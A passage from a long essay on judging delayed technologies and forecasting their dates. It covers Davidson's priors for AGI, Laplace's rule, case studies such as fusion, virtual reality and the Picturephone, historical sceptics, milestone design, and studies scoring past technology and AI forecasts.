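Davidson thought the ambitious technologies were the most relevant class and the conjectures the least relevant, although they had the best data. His 11 examples of ambitious technologies took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so he tried to correct for this by choosing a low figure. He called all four arguments fairly weak.

His demanding definition of strong AI, or AGI, was programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and the chance by 2100 at 20%. He also found that 65 years of failure are weak evidence that AGI is impossible. Someone who initially put the chance that it was impossible at 20% should have raised that to only 23% by 2020. A sceptic who gave AGI by 2036 a 1% chance could not justify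 this mainly by past failure, and must have expected from the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the method, called the method useless because research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. AI researchers also build on earlier work, so their yearly attempts are not independent. Davidson tested models in which success required several steps in sequence. These gave a much lower chance of success in the early years, but after about 50 years their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The objection to the starting estimate is stronger, because starting from 1/1000 instead of 1/300 makes the answer almost three times lower, and little evidence favours either value.

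### What happened next

Five years later, some people in the industry say AGI has already arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also reported that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and 99.9% when the software kept the model's reasoning between steps. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, noted that the term's meaning has shifted since the time when only technical papers used it.

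By Davidson's definition, AGI had not arrived by December 2026, since the best model still fell short of professionals on most freelance projects. He calculated that if there was no AGI by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 should drop from 8% to 4.6%. Both numbers now look much too low because the best score on those freelance projects has risen so fast since 2025.

He deliberately left out evidence about how capable AI systems were, and offered the result as a starting point for people who would then add that evidence. The result therefore does not show a mistake in his calculation. The count of failed years is a weak guide once better evidence exists, because in 2021 it would have been the same whether AI was close to its goal or had made no progress since 1956.

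### What counts as a trial

Laplace's rule can give different answers from the same facts, depending on what counts as one trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, the rule gives a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next decade. If each year counts as a trial, it gives 52%. They propose a rule that does not depend on the length of a trial, in which the chance of no success in the next t years, after T years without one, is 1/(1 + t/T). For a technology that has failed for 70 years, this gives a 12.5% chance of success in the next decade. They warn that the rule is too optimistic when there was already good reason to expect a long wait.

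Their rule removes the choice between months and years, but not the choice between time and effort. Consider a field whose planners wanted $1 billion a year and received $200 million a year for 70 years. It has had 70 failed years, but it has spent only $14 billion. Suppose the first trial has a 1/50 chance of success, whether a trial is a year or a billion dollars. With v = 1, the chance of success in the next m trials, after n failures, is m / (49 + n + m):

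| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Next decade at $200 million a year | Next decade at $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 70 | 8% | 8% |
| $1 billion of spending | 14 | 3% | 14% |

Taking funding into account makes past failure weaker evidence against a technology, as fusion researchers argue when they cite the 1976 funding plan. But supporters who blame the delay on a lack of money cannot consistently expect success soon unless funding increases.

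Money is an imperfect measure too. A field's own budget leaves out useful work done elsewhere, such as the development of the smartphone screens that made virtual reality affordable. Elapsed time may reflect that outside progress better. The tenth billion dollars may also achieve less than the first.

Davidson allowed for diminishing returns by counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 then counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If a field's staff never grows, its 70th year adds only about 1.4% to the total, so another year of failure is very little evidence. AI research was growing unusually fast, with papers increasing by about 11% a year, while the number of researchers in the whole American economy had grown by 4.3% a year. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years therefore raised Davidson's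 central estimate of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

The estimate rose to 15% when trials were measured by the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Davidson cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Computing power was the best of the three measures because it was the main bottleneck in AI, so the number of trials rose as more of it became available.

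The date when the count begins also matters. If no program could have produced strong AI on the computers of 1970, the failures of that period are almost no evidence of whether later attempts would succeed. Davidson tried a start date of 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. With yearly trials and a first-year chance of 1/50, this raised the estimate for 2036 from 12% to 19%. But people have to identify the bottleneck before it clears, and in 1970 most AI researchers thought hardware was not the problem.

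### When delay is strong evidence

Delay is strong evidence against a technology when a feasible version would probably have arrived by now. This is true only if people have made serious attempts with the necessary parts available and had good reason to expect quick success. The hydrino nearly meets these conditions, because its supporters said from the start that the energy was real and only engineering remained. Brilliant Light Power has missed at least four of its own product dates. If a working energy source would have given the company a 50% chance of meeting each date, four misses would multiply the odds that the source works by 1/16, lowering an 80% belief to 20%. The misses probably share a cause, such as a founder who always underestimates engineering, so the reduction could be smaller.

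Delay is weak evidence against a technology when few people have tried to build it, when an essential part was missing, or when a long wait was likely anyway. Forty years without a molecular assembler is weak evidence against Drexler's idea because only a handful of groups have worked on it directly. For the same reason, the delay is no evidence that one will arrive soon. Household robots failed in the 1980s with 4 kilobytes of memory, so their failure is almost no evidence against robots that learn from millions of hours of video. Delay is moderate evidence against fusion, since researchers have made large, serious attempts for decades, but with less money than they asked for and, until recently, weaker magnets.

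Elapsed time alone cannot show whether a technology is feasible. Researchers have pursued controlled fusion for more than 70 years and hydrinos for only 35. Someone who initially gave both an 80% chance of working, with an average wait of 50 years if they did, would now put fusion at about 50% and hydrinos at 67%. Hydrinos would look more feasible only because they have had less time to fail. The mistake is the initial 80%, since well-tested physics rules hydrinos out.

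## How to tell an early idea from an infeasible one

Anyone judging a delayed technology needs evidence besides the length of the delay. Six questions cover most of it:

1. Is there an existence proof?
2. Is a figure of merit moving towards a known threshold?
3. Can anyone name the bottleneck, and is it shrinking for reasons outside the field?
4. Do partial versions sell?
5. Do independent results converge?
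6. Would a working version beat its rivals on cost?

### What each answer can show

An existence proof, such as birds for flight, shows that a goal is possible but not which method will achieve it. Inventors who copied birds' flapping wings made little progress. The lack of an existence proof is weak evidence against an idea, because nothing in nature resembled a transistor before engineers made one.

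Past improvement in a technology's key performance measure doesn't guarantee further improvement. Airliners flew at about 100 miles an hour in the 1920s and nearly 600 by the 1960s, but they fly no faster today.

If other industries are making progress on the bottleneck, a technology can become possible even while its own field has no money. But people often misidentify the bottleneck. The mathematician Charles Babbage never finished the mechanical computers he designed in the nineteenth century. Money and management were probably at least as much to blame as the lack of precision engineering, the explanation the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave in a 1962 chapter (reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*, 2017). In 1991, London's Science Museum completed one of Babbage's calculators using parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could have made.

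Sales of partial versions fund further work and show that somebody will pay for some of the capability. They are a poor guide to technologies that are useless until complete, such as a fusion plant. Sales can also mislead when the product has little to do with the vision, as with Zyvex's chip-testing probes.

Agreement between independent groups is the best protection against mistakes, unless the groups all make the same one. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new radiation, N-rays, which observers detected as a faint brightening of a spark or screen. Dozens of scientists reported seeing the effect too. The American physicist Robert Wood then visited Blondlot's dark laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the observers still reported seeing the rays.

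The cost question separates economically infeasible ideas from early ones. It is the hardest to answer in advance because it requires forecasting competitors' prices as well as the technology's own.

### Virtual reality

In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland built a head-mounted display so heavy that it hung from the ceiling. In the first half of the 1990s, customers could not get a tolerable picture at a low price. Around 1990 Jaron Lanier's company, VPL, sold a headset for about $9,400, and the computers that drew its pictures cost many times more. Nintendo's Virtual Boy cost $180 in 1995, but it showed only red images and left the market within a year.

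Even then, the answers to the six questions would have been fairly hopeful. Flight simulators already produced a convincing illusion, and airlines and air forces paid millions of dollars for them. Resolution and delay had rough thresholds, and both were improving. Other industries were also working hard to reduce the price of components, the bottleneck Lanier named.

By 2013 phone makers were selling a billion smartphones a year, many with sharp screens and motion sensors. Oculus sold its first developer kit that year for $300, and its second kit used a Samsung phone's screen. By the end of 2016 Oculus, Sony and HTC were all selling virtual reality headsets that worked.

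The questions would have been less useful for predicting how many people would want a virtual reality headset. Facebook's parent company, Meta, had lost more than $70 billion on its headset and smart-glasses division by the end of 2025. Virtual reality was an early idea, since its missing parts eventually arrived, but a company that was right about that could still spend too much on it.

### The videophone

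AT&T showed its Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair and began commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970. The project cost nearly half a billion dollars, according to *Stories of Tech Failure* (Crotty, 2014). A subscription cost $160 a month, more than $1,300 in today's money, and included only half an hour of calls. The service opened with 38 sets at eight companies, so a subscriber could call at most 37 other sets, including those at their own company.

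The usual explanation for the Picturephone's failure, that people did not want to be seen, had some support. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* notes that one of its biggest selling points was that it was easy to turn off. *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) found that people liked the Picturephone but did not want to use it themselves, and concluded that the problem was its perceived usefulness, not its technology.

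That was a fair account of what customers thought, but the Picturephone's usefulness depended on its technology. Its signal used about 250 times as much network capacity as a voice call. This made the service expensive, so few people subscribed, and a videophone is nearly useless if nobody else has one. Digital compression, faster networks and phone cameras later made adding a picture to a call almost free. People got the equipment for other reasons, so they no longer had to decide whether video calls were worth paying for.

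The sceptics were right that some people don't want to be seen on calls, and many still switch off their cameras in meetings. But they wrongly assumed that people who refused video calls at $160 a month would refuse them at any price. An observer in 1972 who asked only whether partial versions were selling would have made the same mistake, but could have avoided it by also asking what made the calls expensive and whether that cost was falling.

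### The nuclear-powered aircraft

A nuclear-powered bomber could in theory have stayed in the air for days without refuelling. The United States began work on one in 1946. Two years later, an official study judged such an aircraft feasible and predicted it would take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion, according to *Giving Wings To The Atom*. In the simplest design, air passed through a hot reactor instead of a combustion chamber and then drove a turbine. General Electric ran jet engines this way on the ground.

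The engines worked, but President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion. *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), by the US government's auditors, the GAO, found that the programme had never built a prototype or flown an aircraft on nuclear power. The review also criticised frequent changes of emphasis. As with fusion, supporters could say that the programme had received less money than planned.

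The main bottleneck was the weight of the shield protecting the crew, and more money would not have removed it. A little over a centimetre of lead halves a reactor's gamma radiation, so reducing it a thousandfold takes ten halvings, or about 12 centimetres of lead, which weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes per square metre. Designers could put the crew far from the reactor and shield only some directions, but progress in other industries was not going to make lead absorb more radiation per kilogram. A crash would also have scattered radioactive material.

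Meanwhile, the alternatives to a nuclear aircraft improved. In 1957 three American B-52 bombers flew round the world without landing by refuelling in the air, and long-range missiles, which needed no crew, soon followed. Air Force Materiel Command states that the early research proved a nuclear aircraft feasible. That may be true of the physics, but the aircraft would have been heavy and dangerous, and cheaper machines could do the same job.

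Project Pluto, a related project, shows that removing the bottleneck would not have been enough. It developed a nuclear engine for an unmanned missile, which needed no crew shield. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the project had met or exceeded essentially all its technical and budget goals over ten years and was still close to cancellation. By 1964, the Pentagon had ballistic missiles that were faster and did not spread radioactive exhaust along their route, and it ended the project that year.

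### The questions applied to the six cases

These are the answers as of December 2026:

| Case | Existence proof | Figure of merit nearing a threshold | Bottleneck shrinking from outside | Partial versions sell | Independent results converge | Would beat rivals on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly | Unclear |
| Household robots | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
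| Molecular nanotechnology | Partly | No | Partly | No | Not yet | Unclear |
| Strong AI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Driverless cars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Cold fusion and hydrinos | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if real |

Fusion has gained from better superconductors, but few other industries need to breed tritium or build walls that survive fast neutrons. Experimental results converge for tokamaks, which many laboratories have built, but not yet for Helion's machine. The cost of fusion electricity depends on construction costs and running time that nobody has measured.

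Household robots benefit from cheaper cameras and better AI, but touch sensors have not improved as much. Companies can measure the share of chores a robot finishes, but they choose different chores and mostly test their own machines. Whether a robot would be cheaper than a cleaner depends on how much remote help it needs.

Living cells only partly show that molecular nanotechnology is possible, because they build with soft molecules, mostly in water. Quantum-computing research has improved some of the methods it would need, but the tools that place carbon come from a single company. Nobody can estimate the price of a molecular factory without a complete design for one.

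AI models' prediction error is falling and their scores on real work are rising, but there is no agreed score that would count as strong AI. AI is already cheaper than people for many tasks, though its developers still spend heavily to provide it. Driverless taxis work, but no one has yet shown that they can make money.

Muon-catalyzed fusion uses more energy than it releases, so it is not an existence proof for cold fusion power. The cold fusion and hydrino row has only one "yes", for cost, which helps explain why people keep funding these ideas.

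One clear failure can outweigh several successes, as cost did for the nuclear missile, so adding up the yeses in each row would be a mistake.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

It is fairer to test the questions against verdicts that experts gave before they knew the outcome. Clarke divided mistaken verdicts of impossibility into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the critic has the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support, as he explained in the chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that nobody has discovered.

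Clarke's example of the second kind was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars were made of. Within decades, scientists were identifying the elements in stars from their light.

Clarke cited A. W. Bickerton, a professor who argued in 1926 that nothing could be shot to the Moon, as an example of a failure of nerve. Bickerton calculated that escaping the Earth takes 15,180 calories per gram, while nitroglycerine supplies less than 1,500. His arithmetic was fine, but most of a rocket's fuel does not have to escape, because the rocket burns it near the ground. A rocket can carry many grams of fuel for each gram of cargo.

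When someone says physics forbids an idea, it helps to check whether the argument depends on an assumption about the design or on measured physical behaviour. Bickerton's argument depended on a poor assumption about the design, which an engineer could change. The case against the hydrino depends on the measured behaviour of hydrogen, so redesigning the device would not answer it.

Clarke concluded that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". His examples cannot support this conclusion, because he collected cases in which sceptics had been wrong. The French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines. The Academy was right, so few people tell that story. Clarke also erred in the other direction, saying in a lecture around 1970 that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001.

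### Newcomb on flight

Simon Newcomb, one of America's leading astronomers, was the best-known sceptic about aeroplanes. In his September 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he argued that flight gets harder as a machine gets larger, because doubling every dimension raises the weight eightfold but the wing area only fourfold. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

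The scaling rule is correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed, so a machine twice the size can support itself by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb also wanted a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and no heavier than a ton. Aluminium comes close to that weight but is far too floppy. The Wright brothers avoided the problem by stretching cloth over two light wooden wings and bracing them with struts and wires, like a bridge.

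On 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, Newcomb asked how a pilot could ever stop, since a machine that slowed down would fall (quoted in Futility Closet, *Second Thoughts*, 2024). He saw that tilting the wings up would help support the machine, though he objected that this would increase air resistance. But more resistance is useful to a pilot who is trying to land.

This was a failure of nerve, because the evidence was available. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 11 kilograms for roughly a kilometre. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before his death that year, so people already knew how to land. Car makers were producing lighter petrol engines for their own reasons. Anyone asking the six questions in 1901 would have found good answers to most of them, but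 not to the one about cost.

Newcomb did make one sound argument, that the many wonders science had produced didn't mean nothing was impossible. He compared flight to squaring the circle with ruler and compass, which mathematicians attempted for two thousand years before proving it impossible. The comparison was a fair warning, but nobody had proved flight impossible.

### Rutherford on atomic energy

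In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone expecting power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that he was discussing one method, firing protons at atoms. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes another report of the speech, in which he limited the claim to the means and knowledge then available.

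As a verdict on that method, it was correct. Splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million caused a reaction. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the experimenter spent:

(10⁸ × 10⁶) / (17 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 million

units of energy for each unit released. Better aim could not realistically close such a gap.

Clarke was too harsh in counting this as a failure of imagination because Rutherford had not considered that a reaction might release more energy than it took to start. Badash and colleagues report that in 1936 Rutherford said slow neutrons opened "new possibilities" if someone could make them in quantity with little energy. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had been more exact in 1934, when he said that a reaction started by neutrons would be enough if it also released more of them. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard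 had already thought of such a chain reaction on the day he read about Rutherford's speech, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*.

In 1933, the six questions would not have shown whether nuclear energy was an early idea or an infeasible one. The Sun and radium both showed that nuclei could release energy, but the figure of merit was terrible and nobody knew of a suitable reaction. Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938, and the first chain reaction followed four years later. A reasonable forecaster in 1933 would have said that the known methods were hopeless and that a discovery might change this, but could not have used any checklist to predict when.

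### Dreyfus on AI

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activities into four groups and predicted how well computers would do at each. He expected progress with rote tasks and simple formal ones, such as draughts, but only a little with complex formal ones, such as chess. The last group included understanding ordinary language, solving riddles and recognising distorted patterns, and he called it "totally intractable" for digital computers. He thought progress there would need a different kind of machine, and the only known example was the human brain.

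Dreyfus argued that people use context without spelling it out, while a digital computer handles only explicit, unambiguous facts. A programmer would therefore have to list the context, then the context needed to interpret that list, and so on without end. This was a good explanation of why handwritten rules kept failing. He also reported correctly that no chess program of the time could play even at amateur level, though a program beat him two years later.

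Dreyfus was wrong to extend his argument from rule-based programs to digital computers themselves. Language models run on digital computers, but they learn context from examples instead of from rules someone wrote. By 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had already simulated a small neural network on an ordinary IBM computer, so Dreyfus had evidence that a digital machine could imitate a brain-like one. His mistake was mainly a failure of imagination, since he could not have known that a vastly larger network would handle language.

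For AI in 1965, the answers to these questions would have been mixed. The brain showed that intelligence was physically possible, and computers were rapidly getting faster, but the field had no standard measure of progress and most researchers were wrong about what was holding it back. Dreyfus deserves credit for listing specific tasks he thought computers couldn't do, because anyone can now check the list and see that he was wrong.

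His own comparison with alchemy suggests that a method's failure is strong evidence against the method but much weaker evidence against the goal. Alchemists could not make gold by chemistry, but physicists later made tiny amounts by changing atomic nuclei, at a cost far above the gold's price.

### Are the questions fitted to the answers?

A critic could object that anyone can write a good checklist after seeing which technologies succeeded. The danger is real, especially with few examples. If the answers were coin flips, a yes-or-no question would match the outcomes of six cases once in 64 tries. Someone who tried 50 such questions would have about a 54% chance of finding at least one that matched all six perfectly:

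1 − (63/64)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.54

Hindsight makes it easy to say that virtual reality needed phone screens, but an observer in 1990 might have blamed the software or the lack of anything to do in a virtual world.

This problem affects some questions much less than others. An observer can usually check in advance whether an existence proof exists, whether partial versions are selling and whether independent groups agree. A figure of merit is also reliable if the field set its threshold before approaching it, as fusion researchers did in the 1950s. The bottleneck and the eventual cost are guesses until late in the process, so they deserve less weight. Most of the six cases are still unresolved, so the answers in the table are largely predictions and could be wrong.

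### How to write a telling milestone

A company can produce better evidence by agreeing to a test before it knows the result. Missing a milestone counts against the startup premise only if the company would probably have met it had the premise been true. Suppose an investor thinks a premise is as likely to be true as false. A company with a true premise would meet the milestone 90% of the time, and one with a false premise 10% of the time. If the company misses, the odds change from 1:1 to:

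0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9

The investor should now give the premise a 10% chance. If the figures were 50% and 40% instead, a miss would lower the chance only from 50% to about 45%, and the company could reasonably carry on as before.

For a company whose premise is that its robot can do a household's laundry unaided, "Demonstrate autonomous laundry folding by 2028" is a poor milestone, because one good video would meet it. A better milestone would require the robot, within 18 months of the company receiving $50 million, to fold and put away at least 90 of 100 loads in 20 homes that an outside tester chooses. Each load would have to take under an hour, with no remote operator, and the tester would publish every attempt.

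Because the clock starts when the money arrives, the company can't blame a lack of funds. Testing in unfamiliar homes keeps it from rehearsing, and counting every attempt keeps it from showing only the successes. Without the time limit, a robot that needs 25 minutes per towel would pass.

For a fusion company that promises net electricity, the equivalent would be a meter on the site's grid connection. Over an agreed period, the site would have to send out more electricity than it took in, including the power for magnets, pumps and cooling. With this definition, Helion could not have argued later, as it did, that "net electricity" was unclear.

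Even a strict test can be so hard that failing it reveals little about whether an idea is feasible. Every team failed DARPA's 2004 desert race, but this was weak evidence against driverless cars because even a team with a sound approach would probably have failed at its first attempt.

Founders should therefore state both the milestone and their chance of reaching it, because a miss that would be unsurprising at 20% is serious at 90%. Few founders who need money will volunteer the lower figure, so investors should make their own estimate before they agree to the test.

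## What the record shows about forecasting dates

Anyone who sets a dated milestone relies on a forecast. Researchers who reviewed more than a thousand old technology forecasts found that forecasters were fairly good at predicting what people would eventually build but much worse at predicting when.

### Scoring old forecasts

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% had come true on time. Satellite broadcasts directly to homes scored among the best, and human hibernation among the worst.

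Kahn and Wiener had expected their forecasts to be far more accurate, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). They put 25 other innovations on a "less likely" list, with odds of up to five to one in favour, or about 83%. They must therefore have thought everything on the main list had a better chance than that, and Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90–95% of it to come true.

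Albright's experts judged only whether something had happened by 2000. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested the dates themselves in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the number of years it looked ahead, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones. Stricter scoring does not explain the drop, because longer forecasts had more leeway, with six years on either side for a 20-year forecast.

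Carie Mullins, a member of the same team, repeated the exercise for the Pentagon in 2012 with a larger sample. Her analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Short-range forecasts again did best, and forecasts based on numerical trends beat those based on opinion. Fye and colleagues had found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

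*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) scored 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from technology to population. About 35% succeeded, and forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than ten-year ones. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, and half of the trend forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural population. Populations change slowly, so the gap in success rates is weak evidence that the method made the difference.

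Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more encouraging result. They collected 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020 from five writers of the 1990s, one of them a novelist, and asked ten senior Army scientists to judge them. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

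| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | It had happened by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 310 | The date was right to within 30% | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins (2018) | 435 | The date was right to within 30% | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working system existed by 2020 | 0.76 on average |

The scoring rule probably accounts for much of the gap between 14% and 0.76. Kott and Perconti would count a laser-guided shell that reached the market in 2003 as a success, but a 1995 forecast that it would arrive in 2020 would fail the 30% test because the shell came too early. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and left out statements too vague to judge. Their result suggests that an informed person can look 25 years ahead and name technologies worth working on, but it gives a founder no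 reason to trust a delivery date.

### Were the dates too early or too late?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, and Mullins found the same in 2018. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* reports that in Mullins's 2012 study, forecast dates were more often too late. These findings are surprising given that forecasts for fusion power have been too early for seventy years.

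Part of the explanation is that Mullins measured the direction of an error by comparing the predicted date with the actual one, which excluded technologies that never arrived. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, 30 events come early, 30 come late and 40 never happen. The measured errors split evenly between early and late, although 70 of the 100 forecasts were too optimistic. The studies are good evidence that technologies that do arrive often beat their predicted dates, but they don't show that forecasters as a group lack an optimistic bias.

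### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was difficult to learn much from that study or any similar exercise.

Many forecasts are too vague to check. A 1964 report predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If that describes the internet, the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly if they claimed 90%.

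A high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser would compare them with a poll of educated people from the same year, or with a line drawn through past data, but hardly any old forecasting study has such a comparison. Fye and colleagues and Mullins instead used a hypothetical random guess, which Muehlhauser did not find convincing. Most forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their forecasts. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that video can teach robots dexterity, is an exception. In 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space, running to 2050. A year later he began scoring them publicly in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), without editing the originals.

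Two writers scored famous futurists in 2022 and ran into the same difficulties. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky had a research firm collect predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, to help him decide whether long-range forecasts of AI deserved attention. Excluding ambiguous cases, the firm found that Isaac Asimov was right 44% of the time, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right. Karnofsky judged the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so the firm filled in each author's average time frame.

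The programmer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 7% on a list of predictions for which an admirer had claimed 86%. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* quotes Luu's objection that Karnofsky had put "a very generous interpretation" on two earlier scorings of Kurzweil. Karnofsky himself reported that false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one in the later scoring.

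Luu has the stronger argument about dates. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual rate was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the forecast date from 2011 to 2029, a slip of 18 years in 15 years. This doesn't refute Karnofsky's more modest claim that thoughtful people can say interesting things about the distant future and be right nearly half the time. Luu's evidence on what makes a good forecaster is weaker because, as he acknowledged, he chose his successful examples from memory.

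### Predictions of human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as the 1950s. More than a third put it 16 to 25 years away, whatever year the forecaster was writing in. Experts gave much the same range of dates as non-experts, and recent predictions resembled older ones that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared each forecaster's predicted date for AI with an estimate of when that forecaster would die. The predictions did not cluster shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths, as they would if, as many people suspect, forecasters predict that great technologies will arrive just in time to benefit them. A date about twenty years away may instead be attractive because it is soon enough to matter to a funder, and the forecaster won't soon be embarrassed if it is wrong.

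Surveys avoid relying on people who chose to publish a date. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will outperform people. Some respondents considered when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others considered when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance:

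| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be about the same. In 2023 they were 69 years apart. The wording of the question made a far bigger difference than seven years of progress in AI. Respondents also gave earlier dates when Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% than when they asked for the chance by a given year. An investor who reads that "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" should treat that date as very uncertain.

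Changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stayed the same. The forecast date for machines doing every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release. The researchers had seen little new evidence about tasks like surgery or plumbing that year, so they were mostly revising their view of how fast the whole field was moving.

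Amateur forecasters changed their minds even more. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, the average forecast in 2020 was that general AI was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024, the median estimate was about 2031. The site's definition of general AI requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car, so the date depends partly on progress in robot hands.

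### Forecasts that were too late

Unlike fusion, AI has often reached milestones earlier than forecast. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best AI then solved about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. The score in June 2022 was 50%, so AI had made nearly four years of expected progress in one.

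The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022. It asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The typical superforecaster said 2035 and the typical specialist said 2030. Superforecasters put the chance of gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen, expecting its cost to fall faster than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

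| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, 2009: 244 gigawatts of solar power worldwide | 2030 | 2016 |
| AI researchers, 2016: AI matches the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2026 AI was solving much harder problems |
| Superforecasters, 2022: AI wins Olympiad gold | 2035 | 2025 |
| AI experts, 2025: AI solves or greatly helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 | 2026 |
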